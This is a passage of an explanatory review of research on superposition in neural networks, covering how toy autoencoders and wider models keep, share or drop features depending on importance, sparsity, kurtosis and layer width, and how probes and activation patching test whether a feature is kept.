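# Do neural networks drop unimportant features or make room for them?

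## What it means for a network to keep or drop a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a letter or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called its activations, and the next layer computes its own list from them. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A hidden layer's width, or number of dimensions, is the length of its list. Training adjusts the network's weights, the multipliers that link one layer to the next, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.

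The loss usually depends only on the network's output, so it doesn't directly specify what the hidden layers represent. A layer of limited width cannot use a separate number for every property its inputs might have. During training, the layer may drop properties that contribute little to the task, represent them with the same numbers as other properties, or keep them even though no later layer uses them. The difference matters in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, because researchers often examine a hidden layer to learn what a network relies on. A layer containing many unused properties would mislead them.

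### Features, directions and overlap

Suppose a veterinary clinic trains a network to forward incoming letters to the right member of staff. "Mentions a dog" and "is written in French" are features, which are properties of the input that a network could represent. A feature's importance is how much the training loss increases if the network reconstructs or uses the feature badly. Its sparsity is how rarely it is present. Many letters mention a dog, and an error there sends the letter to the wrong vet. Few letters are in French, and an error there does little harm because most of the staff read some French. "Reports a poisoning" would be rare but important, so a sparse feature is not necessarily unimportant.

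Most work on the subject assumes that a hidden layer represents each feature as a direction. The activations of a layer with m dimensions are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space, and each feature present in the input moves that point in its own direction. A French letter about a dog moves it in both the "French" direction and the "dog" direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), the starting point for much of the later research, cites arithmetic on word vectors as evidence: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long review of the field, lists representations that do not fit the assumption and treats it as a useful approximation. It also defines a feature more strictly, as a structure in the activations that has a causal effect on the output. This section uses the wider sense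 of the word, because under the stricter definition a feature could not be unused.

A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more than m features by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, which is error in reading one feature that comes from other features whose directions overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which fits the clinic well. The hidden layer has a single dimension, and a dog adds 1 to it while French subtracts 1. A positive value then means a dog, a negative value means French, and zero means neither. The scheme fails only for a French letter about a dog, where the two contributions cancel and both features read as absent. If each feature occurs independently in one letter in ten, that happens in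 one letter in a hundred.

How well this code works depends on the readout. A readout that cuts off negative values accounts for about 89 per cent of the variance of each feature at that frequency, and for nearly all of it as the features become rarer. A purely linear readout, a weighted sum plus a constant, never accounts for more than 50 per cent. For this reason, the formal definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

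### The toy autoencoder

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network's data, which makes it hard to say that one has gone missing. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the data. Their toy model is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow hidden layer and then tries to reproduce it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix W compresses the list into m hidden activations, h, with m smaller than n. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The transpose Wᵀ reads the features back out along the same directions, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying out the two lines gives the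 output for a single feature:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal, and its strength is the squared length of the feature's direction. The sum is the interference from every other present feature whose direction overlaps with this one. A slightly negative bias pushes weak interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it. For a feature with no direction, a positive bias sets the output to the feature's average value, which is the best guess available.

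Training minimises the total squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ, L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². The experimenters choose these importances directly, whereas the importance of French in the clinic's network follows from how often and how badly letters go astray when the network gets the language wrong.

These equations don't specify which features to keep, but training can sharply separate the features a network keeps from those it drops. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the model on 32 features with 8 hidden dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95 per cent of inputs and was 10 per cent less important than the one before. The columns of the 10 least important features shrank to nearly zero, and the other 22 shared the 8 dimensions. This separation can also occur when all features are equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore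 (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, made 10,000 features equally important and equally frequent. In narrow models, the features still split into a group with directions of appreciable length and a group with directions of almost no length. They call this state partial representation. In full representation, every feature has a direction of appreciable length.

### Four outcomes for an unimportant feature

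For the French feature at the clinic, training can end in one of these ways:

- The network drops it. Its direction shrinks to about zero length, and a French letter produces almost the same activations as its English translation.
- It receives a dimension of its own, at right angles to the direction of every other feature.
- It receives a shared direction, in superposition, and suffers some interference.
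- It remains decodable but unused. A separately trained predictor can tell from the activations that the letter is in French, but changing that part of the activations does not change where the letter goes.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish only the first three, because their toy model's loss measures how well the output reproduces every feature. A network trained on a narrower task can carry information that it doesn't need for its output. Such a feature still has a direction, possibly shared with other features, but later layers don't use it.

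### Three tests of "kept"

The most direct test of whether a network has kept a feature is the length of the feature's direction. In the toy model this length can be computed from W, and Elhage and colleagues use it to decide whether the model represents a feature. It is a safer test than capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives. Bal trained a model with 160 features, each absent 99 per cent of the time, in 20 dimensions. Every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, below Bal's cut-off for flagging a feature as possibly dropped. But their squared lengths averaged 1.40, and a feature with a dimension to itself has a squared length of 1, so the model had kept all of them in shared dimensions. Bal also shows that a direction about a millionth of a unit long can have a capacity of 1.0, but that result comes from a version of the score that omits the original's rescaling. In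 the original version, from Elhage and colleagues, a feature the model has not learned scores zero.

In a trained language or vision model the directions are unknown, so researchers test whether a feature can be decoded from the network's activations. They train a small predictor, called a probe, to read the feature from labelled examples, such as a few thousand letters marked as French or not. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, provided the probe has not just memorised its examples. Researchers check for memorisation by training a second probe on random labels and comparing the scores. A probe can also fail when the information is there. In the one-dimensional code above, a linear probe would miss half the variance of a feature that a slightly different readout recovers almost perfectly.

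A sparse autoencoder also describes what is present in a network's activations. It is a second network that rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers do not need to name the feature in advance, but afterward they try to work out what each direction stands for.

Researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by changing the feature inside the network and watching the output. They can delete the component of the activations that lies along a probe's direction, copy part of the activations from one input into the run on another (activation patching), or add a multiple of the feature's direction (steering). If the forwarding changes, the altered activations had an effect. Barez and colleagues warn that if it doesn't change, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Under superposition,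 deleting one direction also damages whatever overlaps with it. In the clinic's one-dimensional layer, for example, deleting French also deletes dogs.

These tests can give different results for the same feature. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a close relative of the toy model, with 16 features, 4 dimensions and separate weights for writing and reading. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis and then trained the model to stop outputting B. Their score is the probability that a random input containing B ranks above a random input without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the writing weights frozen, B's output score fell to 0.504, so by that measure B was gone. But a linear probe on the hidden layer scored 0.867, and B's direction kept its full length of 0.2, which the frozen weights guaranteed. Resetting a single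 bias to its earlier value raised the output score to 0.820.

When they let the writing weights train at the same rate as the rest, the length of B's direction fell to 0.0023 and the probe's score fell to 0.511. All three tests now suggested that the network had dropped the feature. But Samanta and colleagues found that more flexible predictors could detect some remaining information about a feature weakened by further training, and they don't accept a short direction or a failed probe as proof that a feature is absent.

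Disagreement also arises in networks that nobody engineered to produce it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a set of activations for each, to count objects. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a patch containing an object more than 90 per cent of the time, but patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe found only weak information in such patches, yet patching their activations could flip the answer from one object to two. The study covers one small model and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that the mismatch occurs but not how common it is. In language models, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for true and false statements and found that the sparse-autoencoder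 directions most closely aligned with it were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

### What "sparsity" refers to

"Sparsity" has several meanings in this literature, some with opposing implications. Feature sparsity is a property of the data and means that a feature is rarely present, as French letters are. Rarity reduces the loss from ignoring a feature, but it also reduces the loss from having two features share a direction, because rare features seldom occur together. In the toy model, rarer features lead to more superposition.

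Sparsity pressure is anything that favours few active units, few non-zero weights or few active features. Elhage and colleagues note that adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations to the toy model's loss removes superposition, and that the loss goes up. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below some threshold of importance. So sparse data can help a model keep a minor feature that a penalty encouraging sparse activity would remove.

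The pressure can also act on different parts of a network. Barez and colleagues describe an activation function that makes the units of a layer compete, so that a strong unit suppresses the rest. Many features survived at low strength in the suppressed units, and a later rescaling step amplified them again. Weight-sparse training acts on the connections by keeping the largest weights after each update and setting the others to zero. This limits how many units feed into each unit, rather than how many are active. Pruning removes weights after training, when the network has already learned what to represent.

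A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe a network using few dictionary directions for each input. This training does not change the network itself. As Barez and colleagues point out, few active directions in the dictionary do not imply few active units in the hidden layer.

### Two expectations

On one long-standing view, training discards information the network does not need. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, describe the ideal hidden representation as the one that minimises I(X; X̂) − βI(X̂; Y). Here X is the input, X̂ the representation and Y the correct output. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much weight is given to information about Y. All information retained about the input is penalised, so the ideal representation retains only what helps to predict the output.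 For example, if a network decides who should receive a letter, and the letter's language has no bearing on that decision, the ideal representation would not record the language. They also argue that a network must compress its input to do well on new data. However, the ideal representation is a standard for judging networks, and Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that the training algorithms of the time would reach it.

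The other expectation, from work on superposition, is that a network stores whatever it can fit. Rare features interfere little when they share a direction, so even a feature that lowers the loss only slightly may be worth storing. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a paper on networks designed to reason through named concepts, presents both views. It notes that networks typically discard information about their input and have no incentive to keep what is irrelevant to the task, but that earlier studies have often found such information preserved.

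The two expectations conflict less than they appear to, because they are strongest for different features. The superposition argument explains why a network would store a feature that helps at least a little, but not why it would store a useless one. The bottleneck argument is clearest for useless features, but it assumes that training penalizes keeping them. An ordinary loss on the output includes no such penalty, so a feature that arrives with the input and does no harm may stay.

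## Theory of when a feature is worth keeping

Keeping a feature removes the error from ignoring it, but can interfere with other features that share its space. The theory compares how these two effects change the loss. A model with two features and one dimension is enough to show the trade-off.

### Two features in one dimension

In this example, the toy autoencoder has one hidden dimension and two features, "dog" and "French". Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. When present, it takes a random value between 0 and 1, which could stand for the fraction of the letter that is about the dog or in French. The loss weights errors on "dog" by 1 and errors on "French" by r, the relative importance of "French".

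Elhage and colleagues compare three ways to use the dimension: store only "dog", store only "French", or store the two in opposite directions. If r is below 1, storing only "dog" is better than storing only "French", so the choice is between dropping "French" and storing both.

Suppose the network drops "French". It reproduces "dog" exactly and outputs the average value of "French", p/2, for every letter. The expected squared error is then the variance of "French". The average of its square is p/3 and the square of its average is p²/4, so dropping it costs

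r(p/3 − p²/4)

Now suppose the two features share. As in the earlier one-dimensional code, "dog" adds to the hidden activation, "French" subtracts from it, and errors arise only when both are present. If "dog" is 0.7 and "French" is 0.2, the hidden activation is 0.5, and the outputs are 0.5 for "dog" and 0 for "French". Both are too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and both features are present with probability p², so sharing costs

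(1 + r)p²/6

Setting the second cost below the first and solving for r shows that sharing wins when

r > 2p/(4 − 5p)

The threshold is about 0.057 at p = 0.1 and about 0.005 at p = 0.01. For rare features, it is close to p/2. The threshold reaches 1 at p = 4/7. If the features are more common than that, dropping one is better than this form of sharing, even when they are equally important.

The threshold falls with p because dropping "French" causes an error in every French letter, while sharing causes one only in French letters about dogs. So the frequency of the other feature, "dog", matters most. If "dog" has probability p₁ and "French" has probability p₂, the threshold becomes 2p₁/(4 − 2p₁ − 3p₂). Lowering p₂ from 0.1 to nearly zero while p₁ stays at 0.1 reduces the threshold only from 0.057 to 0.053. Lowering p₁ from 0.1 to 0.01 while p₂ stays at 0.1 reduces it to about 0.005. In this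 calculation, then, a feature isn't dropped just because it is rare.

The threshold also depends on the values the features take. In the version from Shi and colleagues, where each feature is either present or absent, neither feature can be recovered from an input that has both. The loss from sharing is then (1 + r)p² and the loss from dropping is rp(1 − p), so sharing is better when r exceeds p/(1 − 2p), which is 0.125 at p = 0.1. That is more than twice the threshold for values spread between 0 and 1.

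Both calculations compare two candidate solutions, and neither finds the full optimum. The dropping candidate is the best possible code that gives "French" no direction, but the sharing candidate can be improved. For example, when its outputs are wrong they are always too low, so making both directions slightly longer than 1 lowers the loss. An r above the threshold therefore proves that dropping "French" is not optimal, but if r is below the threshold, a better shared code might still beat dropping it. The comparison also omits some solutions. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the same model without biases. When both features are common and important, the two weights can settle near 0.7 with the same sign, and each output is then half the sum of the two features.

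### Why sharing needs a nonlinear readout

Without the ReLU, a French letter with no dog in it would give "dog" a negative output. This kind of error would occur whenever the other feature was present, so sharing would lose its advantage. With the best biases, the shared code would have a loss of 1 + r times the variance of one feature, while dropping "French" would give a loss of only r times that variance.

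The same holds for larger linear models. Shi and colleagues consider n uncorrelated features of equal variance and importance in m dimensions. No linear readout, even one with separately chosen weights, can bring the total squared error below the combined variance of n − m features. Keeping m features at right angles and dropping the others reaches this minimum, so overlap cannot reduce the error further.

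For the ReLU model with many features, Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of features present in an input. As features become rarer, inputs with one feature or none become the majority. If only one feature is present, any other feature whose direction points partly away from it receives a negative signal, which the ReLU sets to zero. Negative overlap therefore adds no loss on these inputs, and the loss from sharing dimensions comes from the increasingly rare inputs in which several features occur together.

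### Capacity as a budget

Comparing candidate codes one by one is impractical for a layer with thousands of features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, instead treat the layer's dimensions as a budget to divide among the features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features in opposite directions of equal length have 1/2 each, and three spread evenly around a plane have 2/3 each. A feature with no direction counts as 0.

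The capacities of all the features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. For independent features of equal variance, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between the feature and its linear readout along its own direction. In the one-dimensional code, Cᵢ is 1/2, the limit given earlier for a linear readout.

Suppose that extra capacity never raises the loss, and that the weight matrix can be chosen to divide the total capacity among the features in any way. At the minimum of the loss, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 then have the same marginal benefit, which is the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. If one had a higher marginal benefit than another, moving a little capacity from the second to the first would lower the loss. Giving a little capacity to a dropped feature would lower the loss at no more than this shared rate, and taking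 a little from a feature with its own dimension would raise the loss at no less than this rate.

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gains capacity. With diminishing returns, the first part of a dimension adds the most benefit, so it is better to spread capacity over several features. With increasing returns, it is better to give one feature a full dimension before giving any capacity to another, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

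### The quadratic model and kurtosis

To find out which kind of returns applies, Scherlis and colleagues solve a model whose task is to compute a single number from the features, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ². The coefficient vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network compresses the features into m hidden units, squares each unit's value, and adds up the squares and a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

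(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from giving features the wrong strength, including the error from dropping them. The second is the error from overlap, which makes the output respond to combinations of features that have no effect on the correct answer. The balance between them depends on κ, the kurtosis of the features.

Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A coin flip that gives −1 or 1 has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, and a bell curve has 3. If a feature is present with probability p and zero otherwise, and its values when present are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so halving its frequency doubles its kurtosis. Because the model fixes the variance at 1, a rarer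 feature takes larger values when it occurs. Rarity therefore doesn't reduce the loss from ignoring a feature, whereas in the autoencoder it would.

If each direction has the best length for its capacity, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is

2 [ (κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]²

The threshold of 3 comes from the denominator. When κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns diminish and features can share dimensions. When κ is below 3, the denominator shrinks as Cᵢ grows, so returns increase and each feature gets a full dimension or none. At exactly 3, the marginal benefit does not depend on capacity, and the m most important features get one dimension each.

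For κ above 3, the optimal capacity is

Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)/(κ − 3)) · (vᵢ/λ) − 2/(κ − 3)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above λ, and the network drops it if its importance is below 2λ/(κ − 1). Features between those limits share. As kurtosis rises, the lower limit falls towards zero, so fewer features are too unimportant to keep.

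### A worked allocation

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has four features to represent, with importances 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05. The table gives the optimal capacities and how often each feature would be present if its values were spread evenly around zero.

| Kurtosis | Share of inputs with the feature | Importance 1 | Importance 0.6 | Importance 0.4 | Importance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
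| 3 or below | 60% or more | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 16% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 101 | 1.8% | 0.995 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

At a kurtosis of 11, λ is 0.833. The feature with importance 1 is above λ, so it gets its own dimension. The cut-off for dropping is 2 × 0.833/10, or about 0.17, so the network keeps the feature with importance 0.4 and drops the one with importance 0.05. The 0.6 and 0.4 features share the remaining dimension.

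With its importance unchanged, the weakest feature returns once the kurtosis passes 39, which corresponds to features present in fewer than 4.6 per cent of inputs. At a kurtosis of 101, it has 3 per cent of a dimension and a direction with a squared length of about 0.03, whereas 0.05 would reproduce its contribution at full strength. The network has kept the feature, but so weakly that a test with a strict cut-off for length could count it as dropped.

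Scherlis and colleagues also give a formula for a larger case in which one feature has importance V and the other N − 1 all have importance 1. The network drops the odd one out when

V ≤ 2(N − 1) / ((κ − 3)m + 2(N − 1))

With 100 features in 10 dimensions, this cut-off falls from 0.71 at a kurtosis of 11 to 0.17 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. Widening the layer also lowers the cut-off. At a kurtosis of 101, it falls from 0.17 with 10 dimensions to 0.04 with 50.

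The kurtosis threshold of 3 doesn't apply to every network because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it depends on this model's loss and on its assumptions about the features. In the two-feature autoencoder, sharing can be better even below that threshold. If its features are simply present or absent and each occurs in 30 per cent of inputs, their kurtosis is about 1.8, but the loss is 0.18 with sharing and 0.21 with dropping one of two equally important features. More generally, rarity favours sharing over all-or-nothing allocation. Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern in phase diagrams of trained models with several activation functions, although the boundaries moved.

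### How much sharing can save

A feature may be worth keeping even if it lowers the loss very little. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) calculate how much a whole layer can gain from overlap. They measure the gain as the drop in loss relative to a network that always outputs zero. Their model resembles the toy autoencoder but has no biases and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, φ(t) = t^q. All features are equally important, independent and symmetric around zero.

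If no directions overlap, the largest possible gain is proportional to pm. A linear network (q = 1) cannot do better even with overlap. With a higher power and more than m^q features, the largest gain is proportional to pm^q, if p is below about 1/m^q. For q = 3 and m = 10 dimensions, each feature would have to be present in fewer than about one input in a thousand, and the largest gain would be on the order of 100 times that of a code without overlap. The figure of 100 is only a rough scale because the proof leaves constant factors undetermined.

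The power function reduces noise from overlapping directions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct m^q directions in m dimensions whose overlaps are at most of order 1/√m. In 100 dimensions such an overlap is about 0.1, and cubing reduces it to 0.001 while leaving a signal of 1 unchanged.

The gain from sharing is still limited, because its maximum doesn't grow with the number of features, while the loss from outputting zero does. If there are far more than m^q features, most of that loss remains however the network arranges its directions, even though every feature is equally important. Guo and colleagues also found partial representation of equally important features in the ReLU model, where it depends on a critical width discussed in the next section.

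The gain is known less precisely for more common features. The proven lower bound is of order mp^(1/q), and the upper bound, which requires an extra condition on the distribution of values, is of order m. Numerical optimisation at widths of 10 and 15 did not resolve which bound is closer to the true gain.

### The width needed to read features back

Storing a feature only helps if something can read it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activations are a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature. They ask how wide a layer must be for linear accessibility if there are n possible features, at most k are present at once, and no error may exceed ε.

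A width proportional to k² log n is enough to keep interference small. Interference from k features stays below ε if each pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times the width. The log n factor comes from requiring every pair to meet the limit.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no design does much better, because any linear reader needs a layer whose width is at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k). In a narrower layer, the reader for some feature must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input containing those k features produces an error above ε.

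The sufficient width therefore grows slowly with the total number of features, n, and much faster with the number present at once, k. Squaring n only doubles the width, while doubling k multiplies it by four.

Sparse optimisation searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations. It can exactly recover every combination of k of the n features at a width proportional to k log(n/k), so the required width grows roughly in proportion to k rather than k².

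Adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear readout does not close this gap. When the task is to tell whether each feature is present, Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to a linear readout followed by a bias and any increasing function. This is consistent with the one-dimensional code, where a ReLU readout did far better than a linear one. The sign of the hidden activation in that code already separates letters about dogs from French letters. The ReLU makes the output values more accurate but does not help to separate letters that the linear readout does not separate.

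These bounds assume the worst case, where one reader must handle every possible combination of k features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a width proportional to k log n is enough for a linear reader too, if the directions are random and the reader only needs to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features.

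For 10,000 features with 10 present at once, an allowed error of 0.5, a 1 per cent chance of failure and no other noise, Vompa's formula gives about 1,200 dimensions. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every combination takes about 18,000. Both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find a similar split for the toy autoencoder's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when it only has to identify which features are present. With suitable, evenly spread directions, it succeeds with high probability on random inputs with up to about m/log n features present, but it can succeed on every input only when at most about √m are present.

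The high-probability results are more likely to describe a network trained on average loss, since failures on rare combinations of features add little to that loss. The worst-case results matter more to someone who needs to read features correctly on unusual inputs. For some inputs, no method can recover the features from the activations. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and all three are present with equal strength, the directions cancel, and the activations are identical to those of an empty input.

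Capacity describes how the directions in which the network writes features overlap, so it also measures readability, but only for a reader that uses those same directions. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's reading direction can differ from its writing direction. For example, if two features have writing directions of equal length at 45 degrees in a plane, each has a capacity of only 2/3, but a reader at right angles to one direction picks up the other feature without interference.

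A network may be able to retrieve features that a linear reader cannot. Vompa notes that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can in principle carry out iterative decoding similar to sparse optimisation. They could therefore store features more densely than a probe or a standard sparse autoencoder could read them. This is not evidence that trained language models do so.

### What the theory assumes

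All these results assume a known list of features, but researchers don't have such a list for a real network. Choosing different features can change both how important and how frequent they are. The calculation for "dog" and "French" would give a different result if the relevant feature were "is a French letter about a dog".

Most of the loss calculations also assume that features occur independently. In the two-feature model, whether it helps to store both features depends on how often they occur together. Storing "dog" and "French" in opposite directions would add no loss if they never appeared together. If they always did, storing a less important "French" this way would never reduce the loss. Positively correlated features may instead do better with similar directions, so that each helps to predict the other. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", but notes that this makes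 an unusual combination like "Christmas in July" harder to read.

Experiments on the training objective show that the choice of loss can also change which features share a dimension. The autoencoder is trained to copy features, while the quadratic model is trained to compute one number from them. If r = 0, so that the loss ignores "French", the model does best to drop "French" when there is only one dimension, because sharing it with "dog" would add interference and bring no benefit. But a spare dimension could hold "French" without increasing the loss.

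This theory mostly describes the best possible weights, which training may not reach. Bal encountered this problem with very sparse features in a model that had enough dimensions for all of them. After 1,500 training steps, the features appeared to be in superposition. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the model learns them slowly. If training stops too early, they can seem to be sharing dimensions to save space.

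## Toy-model experiments on sparsity, importance and width

Researchers train the toy autoencoder many times, varying the data or the width, and measure the length of each feature's direction to see which features the trained model keeps.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues started with five features of decreasing importance and a hidden layer of two dimensions. They varied the feature sparsity:

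- At 0 per cent sparsity, with every feature present in every input, the two most important features each received a dimension. The model dropped the other three.
- At 80 per cent, the four most important features formed two pairs, with the members of each pair in opposite directions. The model dropped only the least important feature.
- At 90 per cent, all five features had directions, arranged as a pentagon.

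Whether the model dropped the third, fourth and fifth features depended on how rare the features were, even though their order of importance stayed the same.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so a feature that is present produces a weak positive signal for its two neighbours. Opposite pairs avoid this problem because they interfere only negatively, and the ReLU removes negative signals. In the pentagon, the trained model reduces the positive signals with a slightly negative bias, and its feature vectors are a little longer than 1 to compensate for the bias.

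Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions before the most important ones did. At every level of sparsity, a linear model, which has no ReLU, kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

### Phase diagrams for one extra feature

Many features change at once in those runs. To isolate one, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension, as in the earlier calculation with "dog" and "French". One feature had an importance of 1. The importance of the other, the "extra" feature, ranged from 0.1 to 10, and the frequency of both ranged from one input in a hundred to every input. They trained ten models at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

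The resulting phase diagram has three regions. When the features are common, the model drops the extra feature if it is the less important one and gives it the whole dimension if it is the more important one. When the features are rare, the two share the dimension in opposite directions.

The threshold calculated earlier gives rough boundaries. If the extra feature is a tenth as important as the other, sharing works better than dropping it when each feature is present in fewer than about 16 per cent of inputs. That limit rises to 57 per cent if the two are equally important.

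The calculated version of the diagram has sharp boundaries because the best code switches abruptly where two loss curves cross, even though the loss of each code changes smoothly. A small change in the data can therefore take a feature near a boundary from a full-length direction to none.

With three features and two dimensions, the extra feature can also get its own dimension when the other two share one. What happens to a feature therefore depends partly on whether its competitors can share a dimension.

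The map leaves out one outcome, mentioned earlier, in which each output is half the sum of the two features. Tom McGrath of DeepMind calls this the "confused feature" regime in a comment published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The model has dropped neither feature, but its outputs don't distinguish between them.

McGrath's calculation also shows why training can miss the best code. In some settings the loss has two separate minima, and near a boundary, a much smaller range of starting weights may lead to the better one than to the other. Two runs on the same data could then treat the same feature differently.

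The basic results are well replicated. McGrath, researchers at OpenAI and a researcher at Redwood Research all reproduced the experiments on rising sparsity, and McGrath and the Redwood researcher also reproduced the phase diagrams.

### Where the importance cut-off falls

In the earlier experiment by Bal, a model with 8 dimensions kept the 22 most important of 32 features. The last feature it kept was about 11 per cent as important as the first, and the first it dropped was about 10 per cent as important. The ten dropped features together made up about 7 per cent of the total importance. Without superposition, the model could have kept only 8 features, and the top 8 make up about 59 per cent of the total.

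Bal also trained models with equally important features, varying the sparsity and the number of features, but the capacity scores from those runs do not reliably show how many features were dropped. With 160 features in 20 dimensions and no sparsity, the scores imply that every feature has a dimension to itself, which is impossible. This is probably because Bal's version of the score can give a 1 to a feature whose direction has almost zero length. The 32-feature result avoids this problem because it is based on the lengths of the directions.

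### Dropping features that are all equally important

A model can also drop features that are just as important as the ones it keeps. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important, equally rare features in 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the models kept features in pairs, with the two features in each pair sharing one dimension and pointing in opposite directions. Thirty dimensions hold 60 features this way, so the other 340 have no direction. Doubling the width doubled the number of features kept.

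Guo and colleagues studied this effect in the much larger models described earlier, with 10,000 independent features. In the main experiment, each input contained 50 features on average, so each feature appeared in one input in 200. When present, a feature took a random value between 0 and 2. They varied the width and trained each model for 30,000 steps.

In the narrow models, the directions of the kept features had lengths of around 1. As the width grew, the models kept more features, until every feature had a direction of nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues define the critical width as the width at which the split between kept and dropped features disappears. With 50 features present on average, models with 350 or more dimensions kept every feature.

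Every feature's direction had a length of 1 at the start, so the dropped features lost their directions during training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could not have shrunk them because the training did not use it. Training for up to 50,000 steps did not change the results, and the number of kept features was nearly the same across runs from different random starts.

The features had identical statistics, so chance differences in the starting directions or the training batches must have determined which ones the model dropped. A feature missing from a narrow model may therefore be just as useful as those the model kept.

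To count the kept features without choosing a cut-off for length, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio:

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

Here sᵢ is the length of feature i's direction. If k features have directions of equal length and the rest have length zero, r equals k. Very short directions hardly affect r. For example, three directions of length 1 and one of length 0.1 give an r of about 3.02.

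Every model in these experiments represented more features (r) than it had dimensions (m), so the narrow models were in superposition even while they were dropping features. Partial representation means that r lies between m and the total number of features, n. Finding superposition in a layer therefore does not show that the layer has kept every feature.

Guo and colleagues also show that a model with rare, independent features should always represent more features than it has dimensions. Adding one more feature in the direction opposite to an existing one lowers the loss, by the same reasoning as for "dog" and "French".

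### The costs behind the critical width

The critical width comes from comparing what it costs to drop a feature with what it costs to keep one. Let E be the average number of features present in an input. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it is present. With values between 0 and 2, the average squared value is 4/3, so for rare features the cost is about

(4/3)(E/n)

This cost does not depend on the width.

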